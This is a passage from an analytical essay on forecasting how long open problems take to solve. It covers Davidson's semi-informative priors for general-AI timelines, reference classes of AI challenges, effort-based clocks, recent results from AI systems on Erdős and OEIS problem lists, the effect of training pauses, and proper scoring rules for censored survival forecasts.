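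| First-trial probability | Success in first 50 years | Success in first 100 years | By 2036, from end of 2020 | By 2036, from end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 51% | 67% | 12% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 33% | 50% | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 5% | 9% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability. That figure is the resulting probability for 2036, which would have been 15% if the first-trial probability were 4%.

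Davidson's overall figure in 2021 was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. It is higher than 4% mainly because he also counted trials in terms of researchers and computation, both of which were growing fast. It also includes an initial 10% weight on general AI being impossible. The 8% shouldn't be quoted as a current forecast. In a discussion of his post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson says it falls to about 4% for somebody who can rule out general AI until the end of 2028.

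The drop from 4.2% to 2.6% comes almost entirely from having ten years left instead of 16. The estimate for a single year falls only from 1/364 for 2021 to 1/370 for 2027. The calculation uses just one fact from the six years in between, that general AI didn't arrive, so the answer would be the same if AI systems had stopped improving in 2020. Davidson intends the rule as a starting point to which the forecaster adds other evidence. Anyone who has followed AI since 2020 would presumably end up well above 2.6%.

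### Objections to the rule

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls the rule useless because it assumes the same underlying chance of success in every year. As a counterexample, the commenter argues that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing a light bulb, whereas by the late nineteenth century dozens of designs worked and a cheap, durable bulb was nearly inevitable. Another commenter replies that Thomas Edison found his filament by testing thousands of plant materials, each with about the same chance of working. The first commenter answers that Edison's tests were a short stretch near the end of a much longer effort.

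Each is right about the period they have in mind, but a forecaster who can't tell which period AI is in doesn't learn much from the example. Davidson's reply is close to this. He compared his rule with a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, so that the chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, the two models' estimates for the next year were within a factor of two, because the model with steps doesn't include how many steps remain, and by then there may be only one. He adds that a later start date can remove the early years when success was impossible. He discusses the objection at greater length in his response to a review by Alan Hajek and Jeremy Strasser.

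That reply works for the person isolated since 1956, but not for a forecaster who knows which steps remain. In the earlier two-stage example, that knowledge changed a forecast of 11% to either 2.5% or 21%. Researchers have some idea of what is missing for many narrow AI problems, so the objection is stronger for them than for general AI.

Davidson argues against Laplace's rule in reply to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who was tempted to keep it. The rule implies a 91% chance of general AI in the first ten years of effort, he says, yet even some of the best examples of fast technological progress took more than 50 years on average. He also shows that years of failure count heavily against the rule once the forecaster allows that general AI may be impossible, because the rule assigns such a high probability to early success. Suppose somebody in 1956 gives 20% to general AI being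 impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule. Davidson calculates that after 64 years of failure, the weight on impossibility rises to 92% and the chance of general AI by 2036 is 1.6%. (The exact figures are 94% and 1.1%, which makes his point slightly stronger.) With a first-trial probability of 1/100 in place of Laplace's 1/2, the weight on impossibility rises only to 29%, and the chance by 2036 is 6.3%, which is higher than under Laplace's rule even though the initial forecast was less optimistic.

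Davidson concedes more to the suggestion that hindsight affected his inputs. A first-trial probability should express what it was reasonable to think in 1956, but he chose his in 2020, knowing that decades of work had failed. If this made him pick a lower value, the failures count twice, once in the first-trial probability and once in n, and his range is too low. Nobody can fully avoid this when forecasting a problem that is already old. A partial remedy is to set the first-trial probability from a list of other problems before looking at the age of the one being forecast.

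An academic reviewer of the report objected to putting so much uncertainty into a single probability, because it hides the difference between a coin known to be fair and a coin nobody has examined. Davidson accepts that this difference can affect decisions. In his example, only one of five equally credible models predicts that general AI is near. Investing in safety research is worth 3 if it is near and nothing if it is far off, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Someone maximising expected value would not invest, since 0.6 is less than 1. Someone minimising their largest possible regret would invest, since that regret is 1 if they invest and 2 if they don't. For a decision like this, the range from 1% to 18% is more useful than the central estimate of 8%.

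Davidson also admits that the judgments behind his inputs may not change when the goal changes slightly. This makes the rule less useful for open AI problems, where small changes in the goal can matter a great deal. Getting a model to report honestly on facts humans can check later is probably much easier than getting it to do so on facts they can never check, but both problems would fall into the same reference classes.

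### How long AI challenges have lasted

None of Davidson's four classes consists of AI problems. Some older AI challenges have clear enough dates to make a rough class of their own:

| Challenge | Start | Solution | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beat the world chess champion | 1950, Claude Shannon's paper on chess programs | 1997, Deep Blue | 47 |
| Beat a top professional at Go | 1965, an article by the statistician I. J. Good | 2016, AlphaGo | 51 |
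| Predict the shapes of single proteins | 1994, the first CASP contest | 2020, AlphaFold 2 | 26 |
| Drive a desert course without a human | 2002, announcement of the DARPA Grand Challenge | 2005, Stanford's car Stanley | 3 |
| Match the human error rate on ImageNet photographs | 2010, the first ImageNet contest | 2015 | 5 |
| Match the human score on GLUE, a set of language tests | 2018, release of the tests | 2019 | 1 |
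| Beat the football World Cup winners with humanoid robots | 1997, the first RoboCup | open | more than 29 |
| Learn new tasks without forgetting old ones | 1989, a paper by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen | open | more than 37 |
| Elicit latent knowledge | 2021, a report by Paul Christiano and colleagues | open | more than 5 |

The nine problems have a combined 204 years at risk and six solutions, which gives a hazard of 2.9% a year and a half-life of 24 years. With so few solutions, the 95% interval for the half-life runs from 11 to 64 years. Even the upper end is well below the 117-year half-life of the AI Impacts conjectures.

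The average combines very different rates. The desert race, ImageNet and GLUE produced three solutions in a combined nine years, a hazard of one in three a year and a half-life of about 2 years. The other six challenges have produced three solutions in a combined 195 years, a half-life of 45 years. Benchmark designers usually choose tasks on which existing systems already have some success, because a test on which every system scores zero can't measure progress. World-class chess, by contrast, was not chosen in 1950 for seeming about five years away.

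But this line is easy to draw after seeing the results. Protein prediction had a regular contest with scores, like ImageNet, and a forecaster in 1994 could well have called it a benchmark. Moving it into that group raises the half-life for benchmarks from 2 years to 6. Its start date is also debatable. It took 48 years instead of 26 if we count from Christian Anfinsen's 1972 Nobel lecture, which argued that a protein's sequence determines its shape.

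These are also famous cases, and people remember the challenges that were won. The Loebner Prize, first held in 1991, offered a gold medal for a program that could pass as human in a conversation with sound and pictures. Nobody won the medal, and the contest lapsed after 2019. Adding those 28 years of failure raises the half-life of the whole class from 24 years to 27. Old research agendas and funding programmes probably contain many more unsolved challenges like this one.

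The next table puts the three kinds of reference class side by side, for a problem that somebody has only just posed.

| Reference class | Median time to solution | Chance of a solution in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical conjectures, AI Impacts | 117 years | 6% |
| Ambitious technologies, first-trial probability 1/300 | 299 years | 3% |
| Ambitious technologies, first-trial probability 1/50 | 49 years | 17% |
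| Long-standing AI goals | 45 years | 14% |
| AI benchmarks and contests | 2 years | 97% |

Conjectures have by far the most data. They suit the questions in learning theory, where the start date and the standard of success mean the same as in mathematics, but most of their waiting times come from before AI could help. The ambitious technologies are more like AI because whole fields worked towards a device or a method, but the list they come from includes only successes, and the correction for that is a guess.

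The AI challenges come from the right field and include recent decades, when far more people and money went into AI. But they don't resemble the problems that people most want to forecast. All six solved challenges ended with a score or a win that anyone could see. Eliciting latent knowledge has no such test, and the time researchers need to agree on one is part of the time to solution. A benchmark half-life of 2 years is therefore very weak evidence of how long that problem will take to solve.

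### A worked case: continual learning

Training a neural network on something new changes the same internal numbers that store what it learned before, so it can lose old abilities. McCloskey and Cohen described this in 1989, after they trained a small network on one set of addition problems and then on another, and it soon lost the ability to do the first set. Continual learning is the problem of getting a system to keep learning over a long period without such losses.

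Researchers have reduced the forgetting by mixing old examples into new training, by limiting changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, and by training small added parts while leaving the rest unchanged. Developers of large language models also work around it by retraining a model from time to time or by giving it notes to consult. Here, success means a model that learns months of new tasks through training, keeps its old abilities and doesn't need to go through its old data again. No method is generally accepted as a solution in that sense, so the calculation treats the problem as open at the end of 2026. Someone who thinks a model with good notes has solved the problem would record it as solved and wouldn't need the forecast.

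Suppose a forecaster can't decide whether continual learning is more like a mathematical conjecture, with a half-life of 117 years, or an AI benchmark, with a half-life of 2 years. Before looking at the problem's age, they give each class a weight of one half. They then multiply each weight by the chance that a problem of that class would still be open at continual learning's present age.

Dated from 1989, the problem is 37 years old. The chance of lasting that long is 2^(−37/117), or 80%, with the long half-life, and 2^(−37/2), or about one in 370,000, with the short one. Its age practically rules out the short class. What remains is the ten-year chance for the long class:

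1 − 2^(−10/117) = 0.06

A forecaster could instead argue that the problem people care about now is how to keep a large language model learning after its release, and date it from 2023, when such models came into wide use. It is then only 3 years old. The chance of lasting 3 years is 98% with the long half-life and 35% with the short one, so the short class keeps a weight of 0.35/(0.98 + 0.35), or 26%. The ten-year chance is

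0.26 × 0.97 + 0.74 × 0.06 = 0.30

Moving the start date from 1989 to 2023 multiplies the forecast by five, even though the problem, the reference classes and the initial weights stay the same. With a single constant hazard, the start date of an open problem made no difference to its forecast. It matters here because the problem's age is the forecaster's only evidence about which class it belongs to. With these two half-lives, the probability that the problem belongs to the short class falls below 10% after about six and a half years without a solution.

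The start date also determines how much the initial weights matter. Counting from 1989, a forecaster who begins with 99% on the short class still ends up at 6%. Counting from 2023, a forecaster who begins with 10% ends up at 9%, and one who begins with 90% ends up at 75%.

Part of the gap comes from using only two classes, both with extreme half-lives. Adding a third class with a half-life of 20 years, and weighting all three equally, raises the estimate for 1989 to 12% and leaves the estimate for 2023 at 30%. A 37-year-old problem is quite compatible with a half-life of 20 years, so the forecaster no longer has to jump from a half-life of 2 years to one of 117. A mix of reference classes should therefore include at least one with an intermediate half-life.

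Choosing 2023 also implies, by Davidson's definition, that the failures between 1989 and 2023 are very weak evidence about the chances now. This has some merit, since most of the early work used tiny networks and involved few people. But the fault in today's models is recognisably the one that McCloskey and Cohen described, and some of the early remedies are still in use, so those years should count for something. One compromise is to discount the early years, as Davidson does with ancient history. If each year before 2023 counts as a tenth of a year, the problem has an effective age of 6.4 years, and the two original classes give a ten-year chance of 15%.

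## Adjusting for growing effort and for research done by AI

Counting a problem's age in calendar years makes sense only if each year adds roughly as much research as the one before. That is rarely true of AI problems, and since late 2025 it has stopped being true of many problems in mathematics. The forecast for continual learning roughly corrected for this by counting each year before 2023 as a tenth of a year. An effort clock corrects for it more systematically by using the total research that has gone into a problem, measured in researcher-years, computation or attempts, as the problem's age.

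A problem's age in calendar time can differ greatly from its age measured by research effort. A conjecture that was published in 1970 and that nobody has tried to prove since is 56 years old by the calendar but almost new by effort, so its remaining open is very weak evidence that it is hard.

### Ten years at three levels of effort

Take the AI Impacts half-life of 117 years, which corresponds to a hazard of 1/169 a year. Let e(t) be the effort t years from now, as a multiple of today's. If the hazard is proportional to effort, the chance of a solution is

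1 − exp(−E/169)

where E is the area under e(t), or the number of years that the same work would take at today's pace. With constant effort, ten years count as ten. If effort doubles every two years, it is 32 times today's level by the end of the decade, and

E = (2⁵ − 1)/(0.693/2) = 89

| Assumption | Years of work at today's pace | Chance of a solution in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort stays constant | 10 | 6% |
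| Effort doubles every two years, hazard grows with its square root | 27 | 15% |
| Effort doubles every two years, hazard grows in proportion | 89 | 41% |

The middle row allows for duplicated work and for steps that can't begin until others have finished, so four times as many people may only double the hazard. Nobody has measured the right power for open problems. Weighting the three rows equally gives 21%, but the choice of row changes the answer far more than most of the statistical choices discussed so far.

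A constant hazard fits the AI Impacts data on mathematical conjectures even though the number of mathematicians grew, which suggests that the hazard does not follow the size of the field. One likely reason is that the supply of conjectures grew too, at about the rate that Hisano and Sornette assumed for the number of mathematicians, which would leave the effort per conjecture roughly unchanged. Forecasts should therefore count effort on the problem itself and on closely related problems. For example, ten thousand new engineers building chatbots may add almost nothing to the effort on eliciting latent knowledge.

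### Why Davidson counts percentages

Davidson reruns his forecast of general AI with two measures of effort in place of calendar time. Under the first, each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far counts as one trial. A trial therefore takes 10 more researcher-years when the field has accumulated 1,000, and 1,000 more when it has accumulated 100,000.

He bases this on a standard economic model of research, in which technology at level A improves at the rate

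dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. Davidson takes φ to be less than 1, because the number of researchers grew exponentially in the twentieth century while technology grew at a roughly constant rate. Integrating the equation over time shows that A is proportional to a fixed power of total researcher-years, once the starting level of A no longer matters. A 1% increase in total research then raises A by a fixed percentage.

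The other assumption is that each 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing general AI. Davidson assumes this because he doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort required. Someone who thinks it could take a million researcher-years or a billion shouldn't treat the next thousand as equally promising in both cases.

If research grows at a steady exponential rate, the number of trials per year is constant, and faster growth means more of them. Davidson takes 4.3% a year as typical, from American research between 1930 and 2014, and 11% for AI, from the growth in published papers. The AI clock then runs about 2.5 times as fast as the calendar. The 64 years to the end of 2020 count as 160, and the 16 years to the end of 2036 count as 40. With his first-trial probability of 1/300, the formula gives

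40/(299 + 160 + 40) = 0.08

The forecast using the calendar clock was 4%. The forecast doesn't rise by the full factor of 2.5, because using the faster clock also means counting more failures before 2021. If the typical growth rate is 8.6% instead of 4.3%, the result is 5%.

On the second clock, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system to date. This requires a way to convert between research and computation. Researchers at OpenAI found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research roughly doubled in that time, so Davidson treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

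A typical field takes about 16 years to double its total research. From one dollar's worth of computing in 1956 to the training of GPT-3 in 2020, the largest amount of computation doubled about 59 times, which is worth some 190 ordinary years. Davidson assumes that computing will become another hundred times cheaper by 2036. If the largest training run then costs $100 million, that adds 11 doublings, or 37 years, and the formula gives 7%. If it costs $100 billion, that adds 21 doublings and gives 12%. (The lower figure dated quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.)

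These two results average about 10%. Davidson's central value of 15% is higher mostly because he gives half the weight to a later start date, when computers first became powerful enough to run something like a human brain for two weeks of debugging. GPT-3 used only about 300 times that computation, so there had been few failures to count since that date.

| A trial is | Central estimate for general AI by 2036 |
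| --- | --- |
| a calendar year | 4% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 8% |
| 1% more computation in the largest training run | 15% |

Davidson's overall 8% is close to the result of weighting the three estimates at 30% each and leaving 10% for general AI being impossible. These figures, like those in the calendar version, date from the end of 2020.

### AI systems on fixed lists of open problems

Mathematics since late 2025 is the clearest case of a hazard that has changed within months. The size of the change can't be estimated from announcements of single successes, but a few groups have run AI systems on fixed lists of open problems and reported how many the systems failed to solve.

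*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system. A language model drafts a proof in Lean, reads the error messages if the proof fails to compile, and tries again. Other models rank the drafts, and a specialised prover attempts the missing steps. The team ran the system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in Lean, with a limit of 3,000 rounds of drafting per statement. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Experts on the team then confirmed that each of the nine Lean statements matched the original question.

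Nine is too high a count of solved problems for a survival analysis. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, the nine statements belong to seven problems, only four of which were clearly resolved. Whether a fifth was resolved depends on how one reads the word "density". In the other two, the system settled some parts or a variant and left the main problem open.

The same system settled 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work in which contributors also record patterns they can't prove. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave the same conjectures to general-purpose language models with a few basic tools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released only three months after the model inside AlphaProof Nexus, settled 147 of them with a budget of $50 per conjecture. Its average cost per success was about $10, similar to DeepMind's.

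The jump from 44 to 147 is probably a little exaggerated. DeepMind's team reviewed its 44 successes by hand, while Adamczewski relied on Lean and took the statements as given. After he shared his results on a mailing list in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, readers soon found one disproof that confused two sequences and another that used zero to refute a claim about positive integers. Adamczewski advised them to distrust any resolution that cost less than $5.

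| System | Problems | Budget for each | Settled | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 Erdős statements | 3,000 rounds, a few hundred dollars | 9 | Lean, and experts compared the statements |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 OEIS conjectures | about $10 per success, at most about $50 | 44 | Lean and manual review |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | the same 492 | $50 | 147 | Lean |
| Claude Fable 5 | a random 100 of the 492 | $200 | 44 | Lean |
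| GPT-6 Astra, pre-release | 68 selected Erdős conjectures | $300 and 72 hours | 2 | Lean, with statements reviewed by Thomas Bloom or taken from a public library |

Bloom's 68 conjectures are much harder than the OEIS ones. Bloom chose problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a leading journal, whereas nearly half of the OEIS conjectures concern sequences whose entries list no links or references. The difference between the scores, 2 out of 68 and 147 out of 492, therefore mostly reflects the choice of problems.

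Proving a result in Lean also takes work that a human author can skip. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model resolved in an 18-page proof. Formalising it in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that the Lean library didn't yet contain. Some of the 66 failures could be correct ideas that the model lacked the resources to formalise.

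### A survival curve measured in dollars

Adamczewski recorded how much each model had cost to run by the time it settled a conjecture. The share of conjectures still unsettled at each level of spending is a survival function measured in dollars instead of years. This function is probably the best evidence so far on how to design an effort clock.

If every conjecture had the same constant hazard per dollar, settling 30% for $50 would imply settling 76% for $200, since 0.7⁴, or 24%, would remain unsettled. The best model at $200 settled 44%, even though it was newer than the model that settled 30% for $50. Each tenfold increase in spending added roughly ten percentage points, with no clear plateau.

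Equal percentage increases in spending added about equally many solutions. Davidson assumed something similar for AI research as a whole, on much weaker evidence. But the reason may be different here. The easy conjectures are solved with the first few dollars, and later spending goes to the harder ones that remain, as in the earlier mixtures of easy and hard problems. Some of the cheapest successes come from faulty statements of the conjectures, which makes the early part of the curve too steep. The models were also told their budgets, so a run with a $50 limit might go differently from the first $50 of a run with a higher limit.

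The extra runs in *FrontierMath Erdős* show how large the differences in difficulty can be. Besides the benchmark run, Epoch made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all of them the model solved five of the 68 conjectures:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
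| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures all failed. That makes 14 successes in 192 attempts, or 7%, but this average doesn't describe any single conjecture. If every attempt had a 7% chance of success, the odds of six successes in six attempts at problem 74 would be about one in seven million. For the 56 conjectures with no successes, the average chance per attempt is probably below 2%.

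The cost per solution rose accordingly. The benchmark run produced two solutions for roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 each. All the attempts together produced five for over $220,000, or more than $44,000 each.

A forecast based only on those attempts would have been too pessimistic. By late October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, 12 more than GPT-6 Astra solved in all of Epoch's attempts. So a long run of failures by one model at one budget is a poor guide to what the next model, or a person working with one, will do. But extrapolating from the 17 would be too optimistic. All 68 problems were open in August, so at the same hazard rate half of the remaining 51 would be solved within another five to seven months, but those 51 include the problems that have proved hardest to solve.

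### Why none of these figures is a hazard rate yet

A benchmark measures the chance of success per attempt, while a hazard is the chance of success per year, so the hazard also depends on how many attempts people make in a year. At a 2% chance per attempt, one attempt a year gives a hazard of 2%, and fifty independent attempts would give a 64% chance within the year. The true figure for fifty attempts by copies of the same model is lower because those attempts aren't independent. Nobody knows how many attempts are made each year.

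Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college, gave batches of Erdős problems to a public version of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Anyone with a subscription can do the same, but most people don't report the problems they made no progress on, and companies disclose little more. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes Terence Tao as saying, "Successes are announced and failures are not."

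OpenAI's October 2026 release partly fixes this. The company posed about 4,000 problems to an unnamed model and published 372 groups of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's time. The ratio of groups to problems is 9%, but this isn't a success rate because the company published only the results it judged significant, some results are partial solutions, and one group may answer several of the questions.

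The results are also at different stages of checking. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors less than 24 hours after release.

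Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which are the censored cases. With their statements and dates, a historian could treat all 4,000 problems as one cohort and see which kinds lasted. Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself. If so, those questions should stay out of the dataset, because their solution times of a few hours would make problems in general look very short-lived.

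The Erdős database ought to be the best place to measure the change because it has a running count, but nobody seems to have published a time-to-solution analysis of it. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, or 5.6 a month. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* gives 685 open problems out of 1,105 at the end of October 2025, and by August 2026 there were 652 out of 1,217. The number marked solved therefore rose by 145 in ten months. But the list also gained 112 problems, and some may have been solved before Bloom added them. Depending on how many were, between 33 and 145 problems changed status, or about 3 to 15 a month. The rate could have fallen or nearly tripled, so the totals can't replace a time-to-solution analysis.

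Even the larger number would reflect several causes. Sometimes a problem's status changes because somebody has just found an old solution. Bloom added a comment section in August 2025, and the site's community grew quickly afterwards, so human effort on these problems rose at about the same time as AI effort. Many of the problems that AI solved had been forgotten until the website revived interest in them, so the AI attempt may have been the first serious one in decades.

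Dated solutions give a somewhat clearer picture. Of the 110 questions that Yao and colleagues collected, 34 have solutions dated January to June 2026 and 76 have solutions from the next three months. Solutions in which an AI system supplied the key mathematics rose from 2.3 a month to 13.7. But solutions with no disclosed use of AI also rose, from one a month to more than four. Either people were using AI without saying so, or the collection covers recent solutions more thoroughly than older ones. If more thorough coverage explains all of the fourfold rise in solutions with no disclosed use of AI, the monthly rate of AI-led solutions still grew by a factor about 40% larger.

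A proper analysis would follow every problem open on a fixed date, record when and how each was solved, and estimate a separate hazard for each month. It would also have to account for mathematicians who stop working on these problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore". If other mathematicians do the same, some of the AI effort replaces human effort instead of adding to it.

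Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reported in December that researchers had used Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to prove the three-dimensional case of a conjecture that Hugo Hadwiger posed in 1957. This case states that eight slightly smaller copies of any three-dimensional convex body are enough to cover it. A system based on the same model wrote the proof in Lean. The article also reported that Claude had proved Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture, an algebraic relative of P versus NP. If specialists accept that proof, forecasts for P versus NP would need to consider how much of the method carries over, which a hazard rate based on the problem's age can't capture.

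### How far this carries to AI research

Some open AI problems, such as the learning-theory questions in Yao and colleagues' collection, are already mathematical, so AI systems can attack them in the same way as an Erdős problem. AlphaProof Nexus did something similar with anchored gradient descent-ascent, an optimisation method for problems where one side tries to minimise a quantity that the other tries to maximise. The system searched for a proof and a schedule of step sizes together, and proved that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, a faster rate than earlier work had shown. Other researchers have since extended the result.

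OpenAI's October release adds to this evidence. It covers theoretical computer science as well as mathematics, and includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company says almost all the results came from one AI agent working from one prompt. So the 117-year half-life is probably far too long for theoretical questions about AI, though nobody can say by what factor.

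Most AI research also needs experiments, which limit how much AI can speed it up. If experiments take half of a project's time and AI does everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, so research speeds up by a factor of 1.8. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the factor would be only 2. At a hazard of 1/169, a speed-up of 1.8 raises the chance of a solution within ten years from 6% to 10%. A larger speed-up would require more computation, or AI systems that choose experiments well enough to need fewer of them. Running AI researchers also leaves less computation for experiments, because a chip used for an AI researcher isn't available for training the model under study.

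Checking may be the larger obstacle. In a sample of AlphaProof Nexus's failures, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that it often left the whole difficulty of a problem in one unproved step, which restated the original question in slightly different words. Telling it not to do this didn't help. Other failures relied on nonexistent theorems that it claimed were in the literature. Rejecting all of these attempts with Lean took almost no effort.

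A proposed method for eliciting latent knowledge has no such filter. If an AI system produces a thousand proposals and most contain a hidden gap of this kind, experts have to find the gaps one by one, so the hazard depends on how fast they can check proposals. An effort clock that counted every proposal as an attempt would run far too fast. Counting only proposals that somebody has properly tested would be better.

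The systems also appear to do less well under standard conditions than the announcements suggest. Yao and colleagues gave seven AI agents 40 questions that others had already solved. The best agent solved seven without internet access. With it, agents solved up to 27, nearly always after fetching the published solution. They also tended to give up on hard problems before their time ran out. The newest models Adamczewski tested on the OEIS conjectures scored only a few points higher than the previous generation.

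Solving a stated problem is also only part of research. *FrontierMath Erdős* cites the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right lemma is often much harder than proving it. This matters more in AI than in number theory, because several open problems in AI still lack a precise statement. AI could greatly shorten the time it takes to solve a precisely stated problem, yet leave the time it takes to arrive at that statement almost unchanged.

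It therefore makes sense to split an AI problem into parts and estimate the pace of each separately. For a theoretical part, the forecaster could base the speed-up on the mathematical results. For an experimental part, the forecaster could start from the growth in computation and limit the speed-up according to the share of time that experiments take. Where the field hasn't agreed on a test, the best measure is probably the researcher-years of the few people working on one, which may be growing slowly.

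### What a training pause does to the forecast

Pauses in training slow or stop only some of these clocks. Davidson's computation clock counts a trial only when somebody trains a system with more computation than ever before, so a general pause on the largest runs stops it. His researcher clock keeps running as long as researchers keep working.

How much a pause lowers the forecast depends mainly on what happens afterwards. In the example where effort doubles every two years, the chance of a solution within ten years is 41%. If all work on the problem stops for a year and then resumes at the old level, all later growth is delayed by a year. The chance drops to 31%, because the year lost is effectively the last and busiest one. If companies instead keep building data centres and hiring during the pause, and effort then jumps to where it would have been anyway, only the first year's work is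 lost and the chance falls by less than half a percentage point. A two-week pause that delays all later growth has about the same effect as a one-year pause followed by complete catch-up.

For safety problems, a pause could even raise the hazard rate. Researchers who can't train larger models may turn to understanding the ones they have, and work on eliciting latent knowledge could gain more from that shift than it loses from the pause. But if the pause also stops researchers from running the most capable models, they can't test their methods on the systems that matter most. A forecaster therefore needs to know which activities have stopped, who was doing them and whether those people were working on the problem being forecast.

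## Scoring a forecast of when a problem will be solved

A forecaster who claims that a group of problems has a half-life of 117 years expects half of them to still be open 117 years from now. That is too long to wait for a result, so a practical test has to give credit for problems that are still open.

### The Brier score at a fixed date

One test is to pick a date in advance and compare the probability that each problem would be solved by then with whether it was. Suppose two forecasters look at the same ten open problems. The slow forecaster assumes a constant hazard of 1% a year, and the fast forecaster assumes 5%. Ten years later, mathematicians have solved two of the problems, one after three years and the other after eight.

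The slow forecaster gave each problem a 9.5% chance of a solution within the ten years, and the fast forecaster gave it 39.3%. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between these probabilities and the outcomes, counting a solved problem as 1 and an open one as 0:

slow: (2 × 0.905² + 8 × 0.095²)/10 = 0.171

fast: (2 × 0.607² + 8 × 0.393²)/10 = 0.197

Lower is better, so the slow forecaster wins narrowly. Somebody who gave every problem 20% would have scored 0.160.

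Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If the loss is the absolute difference, a forecaster who thinks a problem has a 10% chance of being solved expects to lose 0.18 by saying 10% but only 0.10 by saying 0%. With squared differences, the expected losses are 0.09 and 0.10, so the honest forecast does better. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should stop focusing on a popular ranking measure called the C-index, defines the property for censored data: the true survival function must get the best expected score, whatever the pattern of censoring.

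As *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) explains, researchers have traditionally judged survival models by how well they rank cases. For example, Raff's model of reproducing papers put 73% of pairs in the right order. Ranking can't test whether a half-life is right, because doubling every hazard changes the half-life but not the order. A forecast that gives every problem the same constant hazard doesn't rank them at all.

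The Brier score needs a correction if problems join the list at different times. Suppose a list has 100 problems, 50 added ten years ago and 50 added five years ago. In each group, people solved five problems within five years. In the older group, they solved four more in the next five years. Nobody knows yet how many of the 45 open problems in the newer group will be solved within ten years of joining the list. Dropping those 45 leaves 14 solved out of 55, or 25%, whereas the ten-year rate in the older group is 9 out of 50, or 18%.

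The usual remedy is to weight each known outcome by the inverse of the share of problems the historian has watched long enough to see it. The ten early solutions each count once. The four later solutions and the 41 problems still open after ten years each count twice, because only half the list has been around that long. The weighted share of problems solved is 18 in 100, which matches the share in the older half. The Brier score uses the same weights.

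### The log score

The Brier score ignores when people solved a problem, as long as they did so before the deadline. The log score uses the dates. It takes the logarithm of the same terms that served earlier to estimate a constant hazard h, which are the probability density h·exp(−ht) for a problem solved after t years and the survival probability exp(−ht) for one still open:

solved at t: ln h − ht

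open at t: −ht

The two solved problems and eight open ones have 3 + 8 + 80 = 91 years at risk between them, so the totals are

slow: 2 ln 0.01 − 0.01 × 91 = −10.1

fast: 2 ln 0.05 − 0.05 × 91 = −10.5

A higher score is better. The gap is 0.42 before rounding, so the slow forecast gave these results about 1.5 times the probability that the fast one did. That is very little evidence for choosing between hazards that differ by a factor of five, partly because the best-fitting hazard, 2/91 or 2.2% a year, lies between them. Measuring time in months would lower both totals by the same amount, so the gap would stay the same.

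*Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) proves that this version of the log score is strictly proper, meaning that no other forecast does as well on average as the true one. Jonkers and Van Wallendael (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, derive it from a more general recipe. They first convert the forecast into a forecast of what the observer can see. For a check after ten years, this consists of a probability density over those ten years and a single probability of "still open". They then apply an ordinary score to this converted forecast. The recipe also produces a censored version of the Brier score.

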